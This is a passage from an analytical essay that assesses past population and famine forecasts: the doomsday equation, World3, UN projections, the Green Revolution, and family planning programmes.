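The doomsday curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 percent, and its inventors estimated that its date for doomsday could be off by 5.5 years either way. They said Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The table compares the curve with the UN's current estimates.

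| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth in the past decade, equation (% a year) | Growth in the past decade, actual (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |

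For more than thirty years the real population was ahead of the curve. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, who followed the equation for decades, lists a 1987 article of his called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Papers on World Population*. The total was still ahead then, but growth had been slowing for almost twenty years, from a peak of 2.04 percent a year in the late 1960s, according to the United Nations' *The World at Six Billion*. Since about 1980 the equation has required faster growth than the world has had. The real population was about 11 percent ahead at that point, so the curve did not catch up until about 1994. Comparing growth rates could therefore have revealed the equation's failure more than a decade before the totals did.

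The equation worked for as long as it did because death rates were falling quickly while birth rates stayed high, so the growth rate kept rising as the formula predicted. It has no terms for births or deaths, so it could not predict what would happen when women had fewer children. Even if they hadn't, it would have failed soon, because no large country has grown by much more than 4 percent a year through births alone. The growth rate in the equation passes 4 percent in about 2002 and reaches 14 percent by 2020, which would mean a baby about every twenty months for every woman between 15 and 49.

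It is hard to tell how seriously von Foerster and his colleagues meant the date. The condition in the subtitle, that growth continues as before, makes it a projection, and in 1962 the three published a follow-up about the difference between projections and forecasts. In the 1960 paper they also proposed a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat that would hold the population at a chosen level. At the time this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. World fertility has since fallen to almost exactly that level without any worldwide control. But they also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. They thought people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

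Several writers returned to the paper as the date approached. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. He added that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper ends by discussing smaller families. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation was fairly accurate until about 1993, which agrees with the table. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate dead wrong, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

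Rocha (2026) gives a kinder reading of von Foerster's paper in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, a reply to Javier Birchenall's critique in *Science*. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says it was tongue-in-cheek and that its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts. Von Foerster may well have thought so, but the paper argues the opposite for the near future, since it treats two thousand years of good fit as a reason to trust the curve a little longer.

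Moving the date to 2032, as the stated error of 5.5 years would allow, does not make the forecast accurate. The equation would then give about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the actual number. The stated error measured how widely the estimates scattered around the curve and did not account for the chance that the curve had the wrong shape. The paper contained a hint of this problem, because running the curve backwards puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

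### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) had the more ambitious aim of explaining how growth would stop. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, scientists and officials. Their computer model, World3, links five quantities for the world as a whole: population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

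Two of these feed their own growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which go into building further factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery slow this growth. Industry uses up resources and creates pollution, but it also supplies fertilizer and machines that raise harvests. Food, medical services and pollution all affect how long people live, and families become smaller as industrial output per person rises. Many effects are delayed. Pollution, for example, takes about twenty years to cause harm.

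The book's arithmetic shows why the team thought large reserves would not help for long. If a material would last *s* years at the present rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r*, adding up the yearly amounts shows that it lasts ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. Known copper reserves in 1970 would have lasted 36 years at constant use, but only 21 years if use grew by 4.6 percent a year. At that growth rate, five times as much copper would have lasted 48 years. Such figures were projections, though critics have often quoted them as forecasts that copper or oil would run out in the early 1990s. The book printed the five-fold case beside them because the team expected miners to find more.

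In the standard run, the team assumed that people would go on behaving much as they had since 1900, and that the world had enough non-renewable resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4 percent a year, those resources would last 60 years, and twice as much would last only 76.

In World3, industry needs more and more capital to extract resources as the richest deposits are used up. While more than 60 percent of the original resources remain, extraction takes about 5 percent of industrial capital. The share rises to 10 percent when half remain, 20 percent when two-fifths remain, and 50 percent when three-tenths remain. By then so little capital is left for new factories that industry shrinks. Farming, which depends on industry for fertilizer and machines, shrinks with it, and so do medical services. Population keeps growing for a while because of the many young people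 already born, and then rising death rates bring it down.

*The Limits to Growth* warned that its curves showed general tendencies, not exact values for particular years. Its main conclusion was still a forecast that, if the trends of 1972 continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industry. That period ends in 2072, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

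The economist William Nordhaus criticized this way of modelling in a 1973 article, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. He examined World2, Jay Forrester's simpler predecessor to World3. He mainly objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from data or tested them against it. In World2, for example, richer people had more children, although actual birth rates were lower in richer countries. World2 also had no steady technical progress and no way for people to replace a scarce material with a plentiful one. When Nordhaus changed these assumptions, the model's results changed greatly.

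The criticism applies only partly to World3, since births in it fall as people grow richer. But the model has no prices, so it leaves out the response to shortages that Simon relied on. In 1992, after the Meadows team published an updated book, Nordhaus estimated from economic data that limited land and resources, together with environmental damage, would slow income growth by a quarter to a third of a percentage point a year. That is a real loss, but the rate of technical progress in the United States had been several times larger.

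The five metals in the Simon–Ehrlich bet cost about the same in real terms as in 1900, which one would not expect if extraction were taking up ever more capital. But in World3 the cost of extraction barely rises until about half the resources are gone, so stable prices up to now are compatible with a later collapse. The collapse in the standard run depends on the steep rise in cost after that point, which nobody could have measured in 1972 because the world had never used up that much of its resources.

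### Later comparisons with World3

In 2008, the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with thirty years of data and found that the world had followed the standard run fairly closely. The data fitted less well with the scenarios in which governments and companies adopt much better technology, or in which people deliberately stop growth. He repeated the comparison in 2014 and found the same. He also noted that in the standard run, industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015, death rates rise from about 2020, and population falls from about 2030.

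Gaya Herrington published another comparison in 2021, using better data and four scenarios. The standard run was no longer one of the two closest to the data. One of those two starts with twice the standard run's resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. In both, growth stops within about a decade of her article. She noted that the four scenarios differ much more after 2020 than before.

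Until resource or pollution limits take effect, World3's scenarios resemble one another and a simple continuation of the growth trends of 1970. A good match up to 2000 or 2010 is therefore evidence that those trends continued, but it is almost no evidence about whether a collapse will follow, just as thirty years of good results from the doomsday equation did not make an infinite population any more likely. Turner also found that the world had not followed the more hopeful scenarios, but those scenarios assume policies that governments never adopted, so a poor match was almost certain whatever the limits to growth turn out to be.

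The turning points are a much better test, and the standard run got the earliest one wrong. It projected a steep fall in world manufacturing output per person between 2015 and 2023, but UN figures show a rise of about 16 percent. The world death rate did jump in 2020 and 2021, but because of Covid-19, not failing harvests or hospitals, and it then fell back.

Arjuna Nebel and three colleagues recalibrated World3 in 2023. They used a computer search to find input values that fit the historical data better. The largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution does harm, and the time it takes to convert land for towns and industry. The new version still overshoots and collapses. Most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later, and the decline begins within about a decade. The team chose the values to produce the better fit, so that fit does not make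 the collapse more credible, and the new version has not been tested against other data. It can be checked in the late 2030s. If industrial output per person is still rising then, it would be hard to defend refitting the model again to move the peak.

### How demographers project population

Demographers usually forecast population with the cohort-component method and rarely extrapolate the total. They start with the number of people of each age and sex and move each group forward in time, subtracting deaths, adding or subtracting migrants, and adding the babies born to women of childbearing age. A cohort is the people born in the same period. Endtropy's *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results* quotes the UN as saying that it uses this method, as do the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle.

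In a simplified example, a country has 1,000 women and girls, nobody migrates, and everyone lives to exactly 80. The women aged 20 to 39 have an average of 0.75 daughters each over the next twenty years, which corresponds to a total fertility rate of about 1.5.

| Year | Aged 0–19 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60–79 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 225 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 1,125 |
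| 40 | 300 | 225 | 400 | 300 | 1,225 |
| 60 | 169 | 300 | 225 | 400 | 1,094 |
| 80 | 225 | 169 | 300 | 225 | 919 |

Fertility is far below replacement level from the start, yet the population grows for forty years before it shrinks. Suppose a demographer wrongly expects one daughter per woman, which is replacement level in this country. The projection is 7 percent too high after twenty years, 14 percent after forty, 28 percent after sixty and 52 percent after eighty. The error starts small because everyone over 20 in the year 20 was already alive when the demographer made the projection. It grows because the projection also includes the daughters of girls who were never born.

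### The UN's record

The UN has published population projections since the 1950s. In 1958 it projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000. When a panel reviewed the record for the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the best estimate for 2000 was 6.06 billion, which made the 1958 projection 3.6 percent too high. All the later projections for 2000 were also too high, the 1968 one by 7 percent and the rest by between 1 and 4 percent.

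The UN has since revised its estimate of the population in 2000 to about 6.2 billion, which reduces the error of the 1958 projection to about 2 percent. The doomsday equation, from almost the same time, was 12 percent too high for 2000. The UN also revised its figure for the world population in 1950 seventeen times between 1951 and 1996, thirteen of them upward.

A stricter test is to compare the UN's projections with a constant growth rate. In 1968 the world had about 3.5 billion people and was growing by 2.04 percent a year. At that rate it would have had 6.7 billion people in 2000, while the UN expected about 6.5 billion. The UN was closer, but not by much, because its demographers failed to foresee how fast fertility would fall. By 2020 the constant rate gives 10 billion, about 2 billion too many. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023)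 finds that most UN projections were within 1 or 2 percent of the latest estimates up to 2020 and none missed by more than 5 percent. The UN's earliest projections, from the 1950s, were often off by more than 10 percent, so this accuracy applies only to later revisions.

Projections of world population are more accurate than the country projections they are built from, because a projection that is too high for one country cancels one that is too low for another. The panel found that the average error for individual countries, counting errors in either direction, was a little under 5 percent five years ahead and grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every further five years, to 17 percent at thirty years. Twenty years ahead, the average error was 19 percent for countries with fewer than a million people and 4 percent for those with more than 100 million. In the Middle East and North Africa,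 where migration was hard to foresee, projections 25 years ahead were off by almost 25 percent on average.

Some of these errors came from the starting population estimates, which were wrong by about 3 percent on average because many countries had only old or incomplete censuses. In the most extreme case, Nigeria's 1991 census led the UN to lower its estimates of the country's population by almost 30 percent.

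Projections for Europe and North America made 15 years ahead had 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people over 80, because demographers overestimated fertility and underestimated gains in life expectancy. These errors partly cancel in the total population, so the projections were less useful for planning schools and pensions than the error in the total suggests. In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, life expectancy was almost five years lower than projected twenty years earlier, partly because of AIDS.

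Forecasts from the late 1960s had two-thirds of the error of those from the late 1950s, but better methods explain little of the improvement since the 1970s. Recent projections appear more accurate mainly because they cover shorter periods. Some demographers therefore refuse to forecast beyond about thirty years. The National Research Council explains that uncertainty hardly compounds over the first 25 years, because most of the future parents are already alive.

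### When the population will peak

The UN has changed its projection of when the world's population will stop growing several times. In 2019 it projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still rising slowly. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. The United Nations (2024) lowered the peak to about 10.3 billion, followed by a slight decline to 10.2 billion in 2100, 700 million fewer than it had expected ten years earlier. John Wilmoth, who directs the UN Population Division, put the chance of a peak before 2100 at about 80 percent. A decade earlier it had been about 30 percent, according to bne IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*. In October 2026 the division still listed the 2024 revision as its latest.

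In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecast a much earlier peak in *Terra Incognita: The Economics of a Shrinking World*. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, then decline slowly at first and faster later. They think world fertility is probably already below the global replacement level, which they put at about 2.2 children per woman. The UN does not expect fertility to fall below replacement for another two decades, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

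The year in which fertility fell below replacement is hard to determine, but it matters much less than how far fertility falls afterwards. Fernández-Villaverde had already estimated in *Suddenly There Aren’t Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024), in the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia, that fertility fell below replacement in 2023, at between 2.1 and 2.2. Fertility and replacement level are both close to 2.2, and many countries do not register every birth, so a difference of a few hundredths of a child is within the error of the data.

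Their case for a further fall rests on a statistical analysis of 236 countries and territories since 1950. They split each one's fertility history into a worldwide component, which affects each country to a different degree, and a trend of its own. The worldwide component peaked in 1978. They find that the separate trends are now lowering fertility, with 219 pointing downward and none of those levelling off. According to the abstract, on Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, most of the recent decline has been outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling.

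Recent births in 37 countries were also about 1.65 million below the UN's projections, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. This is the most direct evidence against the UN's figures, because it compares a projection with what happened. The 37 countries account for only about an eighth of the world's births, though, and countries that publish birth figures quickly seldom have the highest fertility.

The claim that no trend is levelling off should be treated with more caution. A turn is hardest to detect at the end of a series, because a few years of data cannot separate a new direction from noise. The growth rate of the world's population was not levelling off in 1960 either, but it peaked before the decade was over. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also find that none of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern, and they offer only a conjecture instead. It is hard to predict whether a trend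 will continue when its cause is unknown.

In concluding remarks that Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, the two economists guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and near 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will hold at about 1.8. They expect a small rebound from what demographers call tempo effects. When women postpone having children, the total fertility rate drops, even if they have as many children in the end, and it recovers somewhat once the postponement stops. The economists add that artificial intelligence or a shift in the make-up of the population could change everything, and they warn against "the pretense of knowledge".

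They argue that fertility can drop quickly because women have children in whole numbers. If, among ten women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and two have three, they have 18 children, or 1.8 each. If five of them have one child fewer, the average is 1.3. A moderate change in the decisions of half the women therefore takes a country from mild decline to shrinking by more than a third each generation.

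Their forecast is closer to the UN's than the headlines suggest, because the two differ by about half a child per woman. The UN also publishes a low scenario, which assumes half a child fewer per woman than its main one. In the 2022 revision, that scenario peaked at 8.9 billion in 2054, as Ritchie, Mathieu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Five key findings from the 2022 UN Population Prospects*. In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation forecast a peak between the UN's low and main scenarios, at 9.7 billion in 2064.

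Other forecasters remain closer to the UN. The US Census Bureau expects about 10.23 billion people in 2060 (Vesti.az, *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж*, 2026), over a billion more than Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect at the peak. O'Sullivan, in *World population is growing faster than we thought*, written for a group that campaigns against overpopulation, objected that the UN had lowered its long-range projections in 2022 even though the population had grown more than it expected in the previous three years. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a new census can raise the estimate of how many people are alive while new birth records lower the estimate of how many will be born.

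The UN's past errors point towards the lower forecast, because it has usually expected too many births and its recent revisions have mostly gone down. But this bias was a few percent over twenty years, which is much less than 1.3 billion people. In sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the remaining growth will take place, the panel also found that the longer projections had put fertility somewhat too low. A peak before the mid-2080s and below 10.3 billion seems more likely than not, but the record gives much less support for a date as precise as 2056.

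Population projections beyond the peak depend heavily on their assumptions. Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, extended four scenarios to 2300, as described in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). In the central scenario, the population peaks around 2080 and falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300, with fertility settling at 1.75 children per woman. Across the four, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The highest figure is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times the lowest in 2300. KC made these projections, which are not forecasts, because people who study sea level and long-lived infrastructure need population figures that extend as far as their own models.

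Annual births will provide an earlier test of the two forecasts of the peak than total population will, because the population will still be growing in the 2030s under either one. The UN expects births to stay near their present level of about 130 million a year for several decades, while a peak in the 2050s requires them to fall well below that.

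## Studies of why harvests grew and birth rates fell

The famine forecasts of the 1960s depended on harvests growing more slowly than the population and on birth rates in poor countries staying high. Neither happened. The reasons are hard to separate because seeds, fertilizer, schools, clinics and incomes improved in many of the same countries at the same time. To estimate the effect of one of them, economists look for places that got it earlier or later for reasons unrelated to harvests or birth rates.

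The figures below, mostly from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, show how much farming changed.

| | 1961 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.1 billion | 8.1 billion | 2.6 times |
| Cereal harvest | 0.9 billion tonnes | 3.1 billion tonnes | 3.5 times |
| Cereals per person | about 285 kg | about 380 kg | a third more |
| Land under cereals | about 650 million hectares | about 730 million hectares | an eighth more |
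| Nitrogen fertilizer used | about 12 million tonnes | about 110 million tonnes | 9 times |

Farmers used only slightly more land, so nearly all the increase came from higher yields.

### Nitrogen from the air

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but crops cannot use it in the form that makes up most of the air. For most of history, farmers replaced the nitrogen each harvest removed by spreading manure or growing peas, beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that can take nitrogen from the air. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat would run short. He calculated that farmers could plough enough new land to feed the growing number of bread-eaters only until 1931, and that the natural nitrate shipped from Chile would not last either. He called on chemists to find a way of capturing nitrogen from the air.

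In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen form two of ammonia, which take up less room, so high pressure favours the reaction. Heat speeds it up but also breaks the ammonia apart. Haber therefore used a catalyst to work at a lower temperature, removed the ammonia as it formed and recycled the leftover gas. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, adapted the process to an industrial scale, and the first factory opened in 1913.

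Crookes was wrong about the date. Farmers planted more land than he had allowed for, and by 1931 there was so much wheat that its price had collapsed. Factory-made nitrogen contributed little to the surplus. Synthetic fertilizer became essential to the world's food only after about 1950. Vaclav Smil estimated that about 40 percent of humanity depended on it at the end of the twentieth century, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the share at 48 percent in 2008.

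Researchers get such figures by estimating how much smaller harvests would be without the fertilizer, then working out how many people those harvests could feed on present diets. If Haber had failed, people would have farmed more land, eaten less meat and probably had a smaller population to feed, so the figures do not mean that half the world would have starved. Still, they show why projections based on the yields of 1900, or even of 1960, went so wrong.

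### Short wheat and short rice

Traditional wheat and rice are tall, and if farmers give them a lot of nitrogen, they grow heavy heads of grain and fall over. Breeders solved this by crossing them with dwarf varieties from East Asia. The shorter plants have stiffer stalks, stay upright when heavily fertilized and put more of their energy into grain.

The American plant scientist Norman Borlaug led the wheat work in a programme in Mexico funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, and took seeds to India in 1963. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up a rice institute in the Philippines in 1960. Its breeders made more than 2,500 crosses a year when India's national rice programme made a few dozen. India and Pakistan released short wheat varieties in 1965, and by 1978 farmers had sown new varieties on about two-thirds of South Asia's wheat land. Journalists called the change the Green Revolution.

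The economists Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, estimated the effect of the new varieties. They and their colleagues counted more than 8,000 varieties of 11 crops that breeders had released since 1965. For each crop and region, they multiplied the share of land under new varieties by the extra yield those varieties gave. They then used a model of the world food market to calculate what prices would have been without the gains in developing countries.

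According to this model, food crops would have cost 35 to 66 percent more in 1999 without the new varieties. Prices would not have risen further because farmers in rich countries would have grown and exported more. The share of young children in developing countries who were malnourished would have been 6 to 8 percentage points higher, or 32 to 42 million more children, and in South Asia it would have been 12 to 15 points higher. Evenson and Gollin also estimated that if poor countries had bred their own varieties without the international institutes, they would have achieved about 60 percent of the gain.

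The model does not estimate deaths, but expensive food and tens of millions more malnourished children would have been a much smaller disaster than Ehrlich forecast. The new varieties probably explain a good part of the fall in hunger, though his forecast might well have been wrong even without them.

The American advocacy institute IATP denies that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of the fall in hunger, and complains that Evenson and Gollin's argument amounts to finding it hard to imagine any other explanation. The complaint is unfair given the data they collected on thousands of crop varieties, but it has some force against the simulation, which can only show what follows from its builders' assumptions.

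Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, relied much less on assumptions. Breeders released improved varieties of wheat, rice and maize in the 1960s, of most other cereals and beans in the 1980s, and of most root crops later still. They used these differences in timing to compare, within each country and year, yields of crops that had improved varieties with yields of crops that did not. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects all of a country's crops alike, such as a drought or better roads. Before a release, the yields of the two groups moved together. The improved crop's yield was 9 percent higher ten years after the release and 75 percent higher after forty years.

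They then used the crops that each of 90 developing countries grew before the Green Revolution to calculate how much it stood to gain from the new seeds. Countries that mainly grew rice gained much more, and earlier, than those that mainly grew cassava. The crops a country grew in 1960 did not depend on what breeders in Mexico and the Philippines would later achieve, so differences between countries' later growth give an estimate of the effect of the new seeds.

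| Developing countries in 2010 | If the Green Revolution had come ten years later | If it had never come |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 17 percent lower | 51 percent lower |
| Yields of food crops | not given here | 49 percent lower |
| Population | 223 million more | growth of 2.3 percent a year since 1964, not 1.9 |

The estimates for a world without any Green Revolution are less credible than those for a ten-year delay, as Gollin and colleagues emphasize. Other breeders would probably have produced similar varieties eventually, and the new seeds reached every country studied, so the calculation extrapolates beyond the data. Even the 17 percent estimate for a delay leaves out effects through world prices and trade.

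New crop varieties raised income by more than they raised yields, because fewer people had to farm and workers moved to better-paid jobs in towns. In a country where half the workers farm, a 1 percent gain in yields from these varieties raised income per person by about 1.4 percent.

Their estimate for population goes against the Malthusian model, in which more food leads to a larger population. Where the new varieties raised yields most, infant and adult death rates fell, but birth rates fell further, so the population grew more slowly. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for their finding on yields. The countries that later gained most had faster population growth than the others before the Green Revolution, and the researchers had to correct for it. The effect was also strongest in rice-growing countries, many of them in Asia, where governments were running vigorous family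 planning programmes during the same period.

None of these studies separates the effect of seeds from that of fertilizer. Short wheat yields best only with plenty of nitrogen, and farmers bought more nitrogen because they had short wheat, so the gains from the two overlap and cannot be added together. IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of agricultural science, attributes 36 percent of the yield increase in Latin America to improved varieties and 64 percent to other inputs.

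### Famine without a fall in food

Larger harvests alone do not explain why famines became rarer, because people can starve without a fall in the food supply, as in Bangladesh in 1974. Amartya Sen first made this argument about the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 2 and 3 million people. He calculated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and was higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Some historians think the harvest was much worse than the official figures showed, so Bengal may be a weaker example than Bangladesh.

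If Sen is right, comparing only tonnes of grain with numbers of people is the wrong way to forecast famine. The Green Revolution still matters in his account because it made food cheaper, so Evenson and Gollin's estimate of its effect on prices is more relevant to famine than the growth in tonnage. Lower prices do not help, however, when an army has cut people off from food.

### Why parents had fewer children

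Women worldwide had more than five children each in 1960 and about 2.5 in 2013. Explanations usually start with child survival. Suppose a couple want four children to reach adulthood. If one child in four dies, they need a little over five births, and if one in twenty dies, a little over four. Better survival could therefore lower fertility from five children to four, but not to two unless parents also want smaller families.

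Parents may want fewer children as they get richer, partly because children cost more away from the farm, as Ehrlich argued, and partly because a mother who could earn a good wage gives up more by staying at home. But de Silva and Tenreyro (2017), in *Population control policies and fertility convergence*, show that income explains only part of the decline. In 2013 women had about two fewer children than women in equally rich countries had in 1960. If the relation between income and fertility had not changed since 1960, world fertility in 2013 would have been about 4 children per woman.

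Educated women also tend to marry later and have fewer children. In 2010, women had almost six children each in the countries where adults averaged less than three years of school. Yet fertility fell below 2.7 children per woman in Bangladesh, Morocco, Myanmar and Nepal, although adults there averaged less than five years of school. Moving to towns accounts for only about 14 percent of the fertility decline in the 57 countries where surveys allow the calculation, because fertility fell steeply in the countryside too.

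The remaining possible explanation for falling birth rates is contraception. Almost all couples who limit their family size use some form of it, but that doesn't show whether they have fewer children because they can get contraception or seek it because they want fewer children.

### The dispute over family planning programmes

In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, the economist Pritchett (1994) argued that couples mostly have the number of children they want. Using surveys from several dozen developing countries, he found that differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in actual fertility, and that family planning programmes explained at most 5 percent. In 17 countries with two surveys, desired fertility had fallen by 1.32 children and actual fertility by 1.08. He reasoned that contraceptives cost very little compared with raising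 a child, so couples would not have an unwanted child merely to save money on contraception.

A mother may be unwilling to tell an interviewer that she did not want one of her children, so Pritchett also used women's answers about whether they wanted any more, and got nearly the same result. A harder problem is that his main measure of desired fertility is actual fertility minus surplus births, so the two must move together to some extent. When he used the number of children women called ideal instead, the match between desired and actual fertility fell from about 90 percent to 65 percent, which he blamed on errors in the answers.

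Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with him that social and economic change matters a great deal, but disagreed that programmes had only a small effect. The best evidence for their side came from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. From October 1977, a health research centre provided intensive family planning services in about half of the district's 149 villages. Trained local women visited every married woman of childbearing age once a fortnight, offering pills, condoms, injections and contraceptive coils. The other villages had only the ordinary government services.

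Within 18 months, the share of women using contraception in the programme villages rose from 7 to 33 percent. By 1980 the total fertility rate there was 5.1, compared with 6.7 in the other villages. The researchers divided the district into blocks, rather than choosing villages at random, so that news and supplies would not pass from one group to the other. Earlier censuses showed that the two areas were alike in most respects.

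*Thirty-five years later* (Barham, Champion and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,820 of the women into middle and old age. Those in the programme area had 0.5 to 0.67 fewer children, depending on when the women were born, which is less than half the gap of 1.6 in 1980. Many women had been using contraception to space their births, which lowers the fertility rate for some years without lowering the final number of children by as much. In 1989 the government also extended similar services to the rest of the country. The researchers found no lasting benefit to the women's health or income, although the programme did reduce deaths of mothers and children at the time.

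Most of the decline in Matlab also happened in villages without the early programme. In these comparison villages, women born between 1938 and 1949 had 7.2 children on average, and women born between 1962 and 1973 had 4.3. That fall of 2.9 children is more than four times the effect of the programme, though the later services reached the younger women too. Pritchett's main objection was that the programme cost too much for any country to copy. The basic services for one woman cost about 5 percent of the country's income per person each year, roughly 35 times what Asian governments typically spent.

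de Silva and Tenreyro revived the case for programmes from a different direction. They agree that most of the fall in births came from a fall in the number of children people wanted. In surveys from 52 countries, a lower ideal number of children accounts for 58 percent of the decline, and fewer unwanted births for only about 25 percent. But they argue that governments helped to change what people wanted. Early programmes had handed out contraceptives with little success, so officials added slogans, films and radio dramas in praise of small families. South Koreans heard "Stop at two, regardless of sex", and the Singapore government gave away key chains and bumper stickers. Pritchett's method counts any change in what people want as evidence against family planning, so it would miss an effect of this kind.

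De Silva and Tenreyro compared countries by how much they spent on family planning, how experts rated their efforts and how many women had heard the messages. By all three measures, countries with stronger programmes had larger falls in fertility, after allowing for changes in income, schooling, urbanization and infant deaths. The published coefficients imply that doubling the spending goes with about 0.3 fewer children per woman. The paper's text instead gives a 5 percent fall in fertility for each 1 percent of extra spending, which cannot be right, because 20 percent more spending would then reduce births to zero.

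This is an association, and de Silva and Tenreyro say that measuring cause and effect was beyond the scope of their article. Countries whose governments worried most about births tended to have the highest birth rates, which had the furthest to fall. A government that can run a good family planning service can probably also run good schools and clinics, and average years of schooling are only a rough measure of that ability. In a later simulation, *The Fall in Global Fertility* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2020) concluded that fertility would have fallen anyway, but much more gradually.

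A large randomized trial in Burkina Faso supports Pritchett on the supply of contraceptives. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, gave some married women vouchers for free contraception and others a 10 percent discount. After three years, both groups had had the same number of babies, and the results rule out even a modest effect. At the start, 92 percent of participants wanted more children, and many wanted six, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, a summary from an international network for such trials. The researchers also tried village debates and a film about family size, but neither made a difference. That counts against de Silva and Tenreyro, although a single film is a much weaker treatment than decades of broadcasts.

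Together, the trials suggest that free contraception does little where couples want large families, and that an intensive service can lower births by half a child or more per woman where many women already want to space or limit births. Programmes probably hastened the decline in Asia and Latin America, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much, and credible estimates vary widely.

### Did the warnings prevent the disaster?

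The argument that Ehrlich's warning helped prevent the famines can be checked by comparing dates, because a warning cannot cause anything that happened before it.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1952 | India starts the first national population programme; John D. Rockefeller III founds the Population Council |
| 1953 | Breeders in Mexico begin working with short-stemmed wheat |
| 1960 | The rice institute opens in the Philippines |
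| 1962 | The institute makes its first crosses; Sweden begins supporting family planning in Asia |
| 1963 | Borlaug takes short wheat to India; world fertility peaks at about 5.3 children, by UN estimates |
| 1965 | India and Pakistan release short wheats to farmers |
| 1968 | Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb* |
| 1970 | Farmers in South Asia have sown nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat |
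| 1976 | Forty countries have policies to lower their birth rates |

When Ehrlich's book appeared in 1968, farmers were already planting the seeds that raised harvests in the 1970s. Fertility had begun to fall, and the US Congress had set aside money for family planning abroad the year before. The book could still have increased support for family planning afterwards, and the number of countries with such policies did grow. But fewer births could not have averted a famine in the 1970s. If the book had cut the world's births by a tenth from 1969 onward, far more than anyone claims for it, there would have been about 84 million fewer people by the end of 1975. That is 2 percent of the population, and all of them would have been small children.

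The argument works much better for earlier warnings. Rockefeller founded the Population Council because he feared that population would outgrow resources and make poor countries unstable. The foundations that paid for crop breeding concentrated on countries that seemed at risk of famine, partly because the American government feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism. Those fears did help to prevent disaster. The people who acted on them thought it was avoidable, whereas Ehrlich told his readers that it was too late to prevent the famines.

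Crookes is an intermediate case. He warned of the danger and named synthetic nitrogen as the remedy, so its later arrival does not count against him. It is hard to tell how much his speech hastened Haber's discovery, since German industry also wanted nitrogen for explosives and disliked depending on shipments from Chile.

### Coercion in India and China

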